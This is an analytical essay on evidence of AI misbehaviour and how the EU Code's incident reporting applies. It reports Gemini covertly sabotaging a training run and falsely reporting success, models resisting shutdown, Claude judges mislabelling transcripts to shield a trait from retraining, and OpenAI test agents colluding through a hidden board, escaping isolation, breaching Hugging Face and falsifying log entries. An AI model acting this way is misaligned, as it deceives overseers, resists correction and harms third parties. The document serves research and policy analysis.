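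In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly, for example by secretly withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. They taught the models to reason about written rules against such behaviour. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert action fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that recognising a test itself reduced covert action, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

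Both models are now old, but the difficulty remains. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cite the Apollo and OpenAI study as a reason to doubt that models behave in audits as they would elsewhere. The team, which includes researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, ran new simulations on models from six companies. In one simulation, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory objects to a training experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader overrules it.

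Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11. In the clearest case, it made the training run ineffective, reported a routine success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one run. The other ten models hid none in a combined 200 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly. Each model had only 20 runs, so one that hid nothing could still have a rate of hidden interference of up to about 14 percent.

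Gemini did not behave better when it recognised the test. In 12 of the 20 runs, its output mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show much, but they are the reverse of what the Apollo and OpenAI study found, which suggests that testers cannot correct for test recognition with one simple adjustment. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produce failures and refined this one largely against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so their figures are not a ranking of the models.

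### Models that avoid being shut down

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. It gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

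Those models had instructions to finish the problems and none to accept shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2 percent in o3 and 0 percent in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 percent only when it was instructed to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction."

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment by the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. The team mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version of the task 1,000 times. It counted the model as complying only if its very next action was to request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

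| What the user or the environment told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after handing in the answers | 100% |

The three versions with perfect compliance also produced it in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. By the 3-divided-by-n rule, this puts the rate of resistance below 0.3 percent for Gemini and 0.6 percent for the other two, provided that the models behave the same way outside the test as in it. That is doubtful, because in a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Among the runs where it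 received a warning and failed to comply, the share was 89 percent.

The DeepMind team concluded that the model's behavior came from ambiguity about which of two instructions took priority, and that the experiment was better evidence of "accident risk" than of a model pursuing its own goals. The fourth version of the task supports this, because a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when the alternative was replacement, and this model never resisted. The team did not claim that its instructions would always work, or that its results ruled out a mild preference for survival.

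A commenter beneath the post thought that this missed the point. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, the commenter argued, so a model that reasons well will tend to discover this. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning in one case, but nobody can write instructions against every harmful shortcut. Someone defending the analysis replied that the experiment is evidence only that a model will avoid a particular shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, not that training has made the model protective of itself in general. The commenter answered that this is enough to worry about, because a more capable model will apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

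They disagree about what future models will do, but both accept that these models acted to finish the task. This is goal-directed behaviour in the undemanding sense, and the user supplied the goal, as in Reed and colleagues' account of agents that break constraints. The Code's concern about models that humans cannot shut down therefore doesn't depend on machines having a survival instinct.

Thorstad thinks the shutdown results establish very little. They come from one study of one task that involved no significant harm, one of the 13 models accounted for most of the problems, and clearer instructions could remove them. But he is asking whether models would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe. A regulator deciding whether providers should test their shutdown procedures can act on much weaker evidence, and a model that keeps going because its instructions conflict is enough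 reason to test.

### The comparison with signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, see a precedent in the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe thrilled her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's longest sequence, 16 signs, was a plea for an orange.

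They find similar faults in research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. One is reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. Few people who repeat the story mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model.

Another fault is the lack of a null hypothesis, a mundane explanation that the experiment could rule out. In one study of sandbagging, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that models can underperform, but a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that many shutdown results seem menacing because of the cover story. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and also told it that another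 was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about mental language bears most directly on the Code. They discuss a study which found that models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often "know" when they are being evaluated. They object that a program that can sort indoor from outdoor photographs does not know whether its own computer is indoors. The Code uses "know" in the same loose way. But a reliable response to the signs of a test is enough to make the test invalid, whether or not the model knows anything.

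Summerfield and colleagues would also reserve "deception" for cases where a model misleads someone while internally representing the truth, and they ask researchers to be careful with the word where nobody can establish that. The Code's definition has no such condition, so an assessor could record deception under the Code where Summerfield and colleagues would find only a false statement. The Code's use of the word is therefore weaker evidence of a belief that models scheme than it seems.

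Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence. They reply that the importance of an outcome should not change how researchers read their data. That is right about research, though the Code's precautionary principle allows action on incomplete evidence. They also anticipate the objection that the capability to scheme is dangerous enough by itself. They reply that a capable model without the propensity to scheme is much less dangerous, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. They accept that the comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because models are improving fast.

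The UK AI Security Institute, where these critics work, has taken up part of their challenge by developing methods for finding out when and why models act against their users' intentions. Its *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the criticisms that researchers find bad behaviour by searching for it, so its frequency in real use is unknown, and that much of it has possible benign explanations.

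### Evidence that would favour a goal

To tell whether a model's behavior reflects a goal or a pattern of response, an experimenter can change only the consequences of its choices, as Kenton and colleagues did with their mouse, while keeping the material the model reads nearly the same.

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on finding the causes of worrying behaviour, warns that confusion can produce the same actions as bad intent, and tests its method in six simulated settings. A related post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, reports that carefully changing the prompt or the environment was by far the best way to check a suspected motive. In one case, DeepSeek R1 deceived someone, apparently to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had invented for it. However, it is hard to know what a change in the prompt has actually altered. *How to design environments for understanding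 model motives* adds that if a scenario contains conflicting instructions or accidental nudges, investigators will often find those instead of the model's motives.

An experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes close to what is needed. They asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions in 18 transcripts. In each transcript, Sonnet had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, the developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. In another, it would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for that purpose.

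Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 calls when the correct label would discourage refusals, and in 3.3 percent when it would have the opposite effect. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions. A general habit of excusing ethical refusals would have produced errors in both, as would a general suspicion of training, since both prompts mentioned training. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate showed a similar drop, from 85.6 to 16.7 percent.

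Ambiguity still explains a good deal. When the researchers defined "non-compliant" strictly, Mythos Preview's errors in the first version fell to 6.7 percent, and in most calls it gave no valid label, usually because it refused to. The researchers also tried the looser definition with an explicit option to decline. Claude models mostly declined, but several still gave wrong labels, in up to 26.7 percent of calls. When the consequence was reversed, they gave wrong labels in at most 3.3 percent. Confusion explains these errors poorly, because they nearly disappeared when only the consequence changed, and the models could have declined.

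In the first version, models from other companies made far fewer errors, with rates between 1.1 and 14.4 percent for the four that Lynch and colleagues single out. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so these results don't show that the other models are better judges in general.

Of these experiments, the labelling test supports the critic most. The judges adjusted their answers to protect a trait in future models, which is close to the Code's "harmful resistance to goal modification" and is evidence of a goal-directed system by Kenton and colleagues' standard. But the trait was a readiness to refuse unethical orders, which Anthropic's training had probably encouraged, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that models develop goals unrelated to anything people taught them.

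It also leaves open how far the goal extends. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose willingness to betray a friend on stage is a poor predictor of what they do at home. To answer them, a researcher would have to find a model pursuing the same outcome by different means in unrelated tasks, including some it could not recognise as tests. Nobody has reported that in these experiments, and a single stable goal would hardly explain one result from Lynch and colleagues. They had GPT-5.5 work on the laptop of a fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. It altered the company's records for him in 13 of 20 runs, but in another run it disobeyed him and warned the investors.

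The right fix for a judge that mislabels transcripts depends on the cause. If the question is vague, a clearer one should solve the problem. If the judge is influenced by the consequences, the provider can leave them out of the prompt, although Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 27.8 percent of calls when the researchers did this.

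## How the incidents of 2026 were explained

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No user had asked for this, so misuse cannot explain it. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to faults in its tests and training, while outside investigators attribute it mainly to what the agents were trying to achieve. This case should show whether applying the EU's rules requires choosing between those explanations.

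Both accounts, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models and could remove non-public information from METR's text.

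### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task requires a model to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

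About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a server that supplied software packages. According to METR, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

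Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the string. ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

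### Answers or the grader

The first explanation was that the agents wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that the models were "just completing a task" and did not know they were hacking. OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

METR, by contrast, thinks the attack was mainly about "understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read their logs and reject any string they had not obtained through the specified flaw, an idea they apparently took from the published paper on ExploitGym. They broke into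 Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning about this check. OpenAI had not installed one, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks.

METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents from the hour when most joined the attack. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The main motive was the grader for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. These numbers are shaky because METR had no time to check the classification carefully, and Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect what produced its behaviour. The better evidence for METR's view is that the agents carried on after they had the strings.

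A simple drive to pass the test doesn't explain some of the behaviour. Agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. One agent with a very large budget left agreed in its reasoning to end its run early after others urged it to. OpenAI suspects that models learned to cooperate in training, where they used an official tool to collaborate, and carried the habit over to settings without one. METR calls the behaviour altruism but did not investigate how it arose.

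### What a misconfigured test explains

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs after the Hugging Face breach. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and Claude got in through weak passwords or unprotected access points, not through newly discovered flaws. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches, on 5 August and in September respectively, and attributed them largely to misconfigured tests.

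There were three incidents in 140,000 runs, but most of those runs presumably had no open connection. To estimate how often Claude would break into a real system when it can, Anthropic would have to count only the runs that had one.

A misconfiguration explains how a model could reach an outside company but not why it broke in, since a chess program with the same connection would not have done so. In a hacking test, the instructions explain much of the rest. The tester tells the model to break into something, and a model that mistakes a real company's server for the practice target is following those instructions but attacking the wrong system. A tester who finds that this has happened should close the connection and label the targets more clearly, and has little reason to ask about the model's motives.

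The Hugging Face breach was not a mistake of that kind. METR checked samples of the agents' logs and found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Some agents stated in their reasoning that the user had authorised only the practice server. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible, its peers were taking part and it should continue. The logs are evidence against Fortune's early claim that the models did not know they were hacking.

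Opportunity also doesn't explain why agents in the same position behaved differently. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. But METR found one that declined because the activity looked malicious. Another, which probably took part in the attack, vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, on the grounds that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

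Still, defenders of the accident explanation can point out that the behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its coding customers. Google DeepMind similarly found that clear instructions ended most resistance to shutdown. OpenAI's result suggests that the agents had a strong tendency to exceed their limits under particular conditions, and it is weak evidence that they had a fixed aim they would pursue under any instructions.

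### Who does what in each account

OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), makes the models the subject of nearly every verb. They "circumvented controls", communicated through unauthorised channels and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The goals here belong to the tasks, so OpenAI can describe the models as actors without giving them aims of their own. The technical report is worded less carefully and describes the agents as acting "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". But OpenAI attributes the incident to circumstances: impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other models.

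METR writes more freely about what agents wanted, believed and found exciting, though it usually adds "seemed" or cites the agents' written reasoning. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios focuses instead on the company, which it says "missed and failed to act on" the signs. The technical report also supports this account. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

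These descriptions are compatible. The agents kept exchanging messages, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue. A reader who wants to know who could have prevented the breach needs to know about the staff's decision more than about the messages. An account that describes only the agents' actions can hide such decisions even if every sentence in it is true.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks that a full investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with its root causes. METR's investigation did not cover these questions. OpenAI examined the training, and gives the example of an agent that had to make a social media post show a certain time, although the interface had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common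 during one of the training runs behind the research model.

OpenAI's explanation is compatible with METR's. METR describes what the agents' behaviour was directed at, while OpenAI describes how training made such behaviour more likely. Similarly, a dog begs at the table both to get food and because its owners have fed it there before.

### The report that the Code requires

OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has agreed to report serious incidents in the form it sets out. Measure 9.2 of the European Commission's text lists what a report must contain. The two published accounts of the Hugging Face breach contain all of this information, except any advice that OpenAI may have for the authorities.

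| Required information | Possible entry for the Hugging Face breach | Does it need a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 11 to 13 July 2026 | No |
| Harm and victims | Unauthorised code on 41 Hugging Face servers; four private repositories copied | No |
| Chain of events | Agents exchanged messages, reached the internet and used exposed credentials | No |
| Model involved, and material on its role | Internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol; about 1,300 transcripts | No |
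| Response | Test stopped, research model withdrawn, network access cut | No |
| Root cause analysis | Agents' commands and messages; test instructions; failed isolation | No, but a goal helps to connect the outputs |
| Patterns, including near misses | Message boards from May; takeover of the package server in June | No |

Measure 9.3 allows a signatory to report an incident before explaining it. The initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days of the signatory becoming aware that its model was involved. The root cause analysis and the patterns can follow in updates, due at least every four weeks, and in a final report, due no later than 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. OpenAI connected the breach with its own agents on 20 July, so its initial report was due by 25 July. Nobody could have settled the agents' motives by then. METR later spent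 six days on the premises, with about $400,000 worth of model use, and many questions still remained open.

The deadline for the initial report was arguably earlier. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package server, and they revoked the agents' credentials, treating agents as the likely source. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could answer that only its own research equipment was affected. The two sides would then disagree about what "serious" means, and neither would need a view on what the agents wanted.

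Only the root cause analysis might require a signatory to attribute a goal to the model. The signatory must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and "any failures or circumventions" of safeguards. OpenAI could write that training had rewarded out-of-bounds methods, that the test included impossible tasks and allowed a great deal of time for them, and that the isolation failed. This explanation describes a disposition and the conditions that triggered it, and would probably satisfy the measure.

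It would also not tell an official why agents that already had the secret strings attacked another company. From METR's account, the official could learn that the agents were looking for information about the grader, and could then ask where else such information might be. This explanation is a claim about what the behaviour was directed at, as on the prediction reading of the critics' argument. One episode gives it some support. An agent that coordinated much of the others' work had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice targets. When a search found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its log ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

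### Whether naming a goal would change the remedy

Most of OpenAI's remedies would work just as well whether the agents were after answers, information about the grader or each other's approval. The company is restricting its test environments' access to outside networks, running risky code on isolated virtual machines, and building tools to halt a test quickly. It also wants staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

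OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face, yet a regulator could approve the new network restrictions without deciding who is right. This is good evidence for the view that regulators don't need to talk about motives. Investigating motives also takes a lot of work and can easily lead to the wrong answer, whereas an engineer can test whether a connection is closed.

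The more specific remedies depend on what the behaviour was directed at. If the agents were trying to get answers, OpenAI should keep test material away from places they might reach. That would have done little about agents that already had the strings and were trying to learn how the grader worked. For them, removing impossible tasks, or giving credit for correctly reporting them as impossible, would make more sense. If the aim of helping other agents was important, models need training to distrust messages from unknown sources. OpenAI's plan includes such training, and also training to make models more honest about their failures.

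At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's dataset showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. METR and OpenAI both found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated grader and seldom tried to hide their actions from people. The distinction matters to a regulator because an agent that tries to hide its actions from investigators makes every log in the incident report less trustworthy.

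A sceptic could rightly answer that companies should keep logs where no agent can alter them, whatever the agent's purpose, but this does not help with logs that already exist. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, a regulator has a practical reason to ask what the tampering was for.

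Treating the agents as goal-directed systems that kept looking for information about the grader is enough to choose between the remedies. The case offers little support for the stronger claim that the agents had lasting aims of their own, because METR did not investigate whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### What the AI Office has said

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of the breaches "bilaterally" before going public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it gave this notice within the Code's five-day limit. It is not publicly known whether the notice contained everything that Measure 9.2 requires.

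The only incident report that the Commission is known to have confirmed concerns a different event. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), four researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board between 11 May and 2 July, making 14,666 edits. Some of the agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. On 7 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted a report but declined to say when. He said that the Commission had seen several recent cases of AI systems getting out of control, but he asked that OpenAI's report be accurate about the measures it proposed.

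The AI Office's requests in October were similarly practical. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that officials wanted information about security, external evaluations and how the companies monitor the use of their models. These are all things a provider does, and none concerns a model's motives. No finding against either company appears to have been published by early December.

The legal dispute is about the companies' duties during testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The AI Office's strongest case rests on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, because that model was already on sale. One agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face production server. The tested version had reduced safeguards, but the Code's glossary counts such versions as the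 same model. The internal research model is a harder case, because OpenAI never intended to put it on the market.

Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. The Act's exclusion for research may not allow this reading, but officials could apply the reading by establishing where the model went and what damage it did, even if they never agreed on why the model did this.
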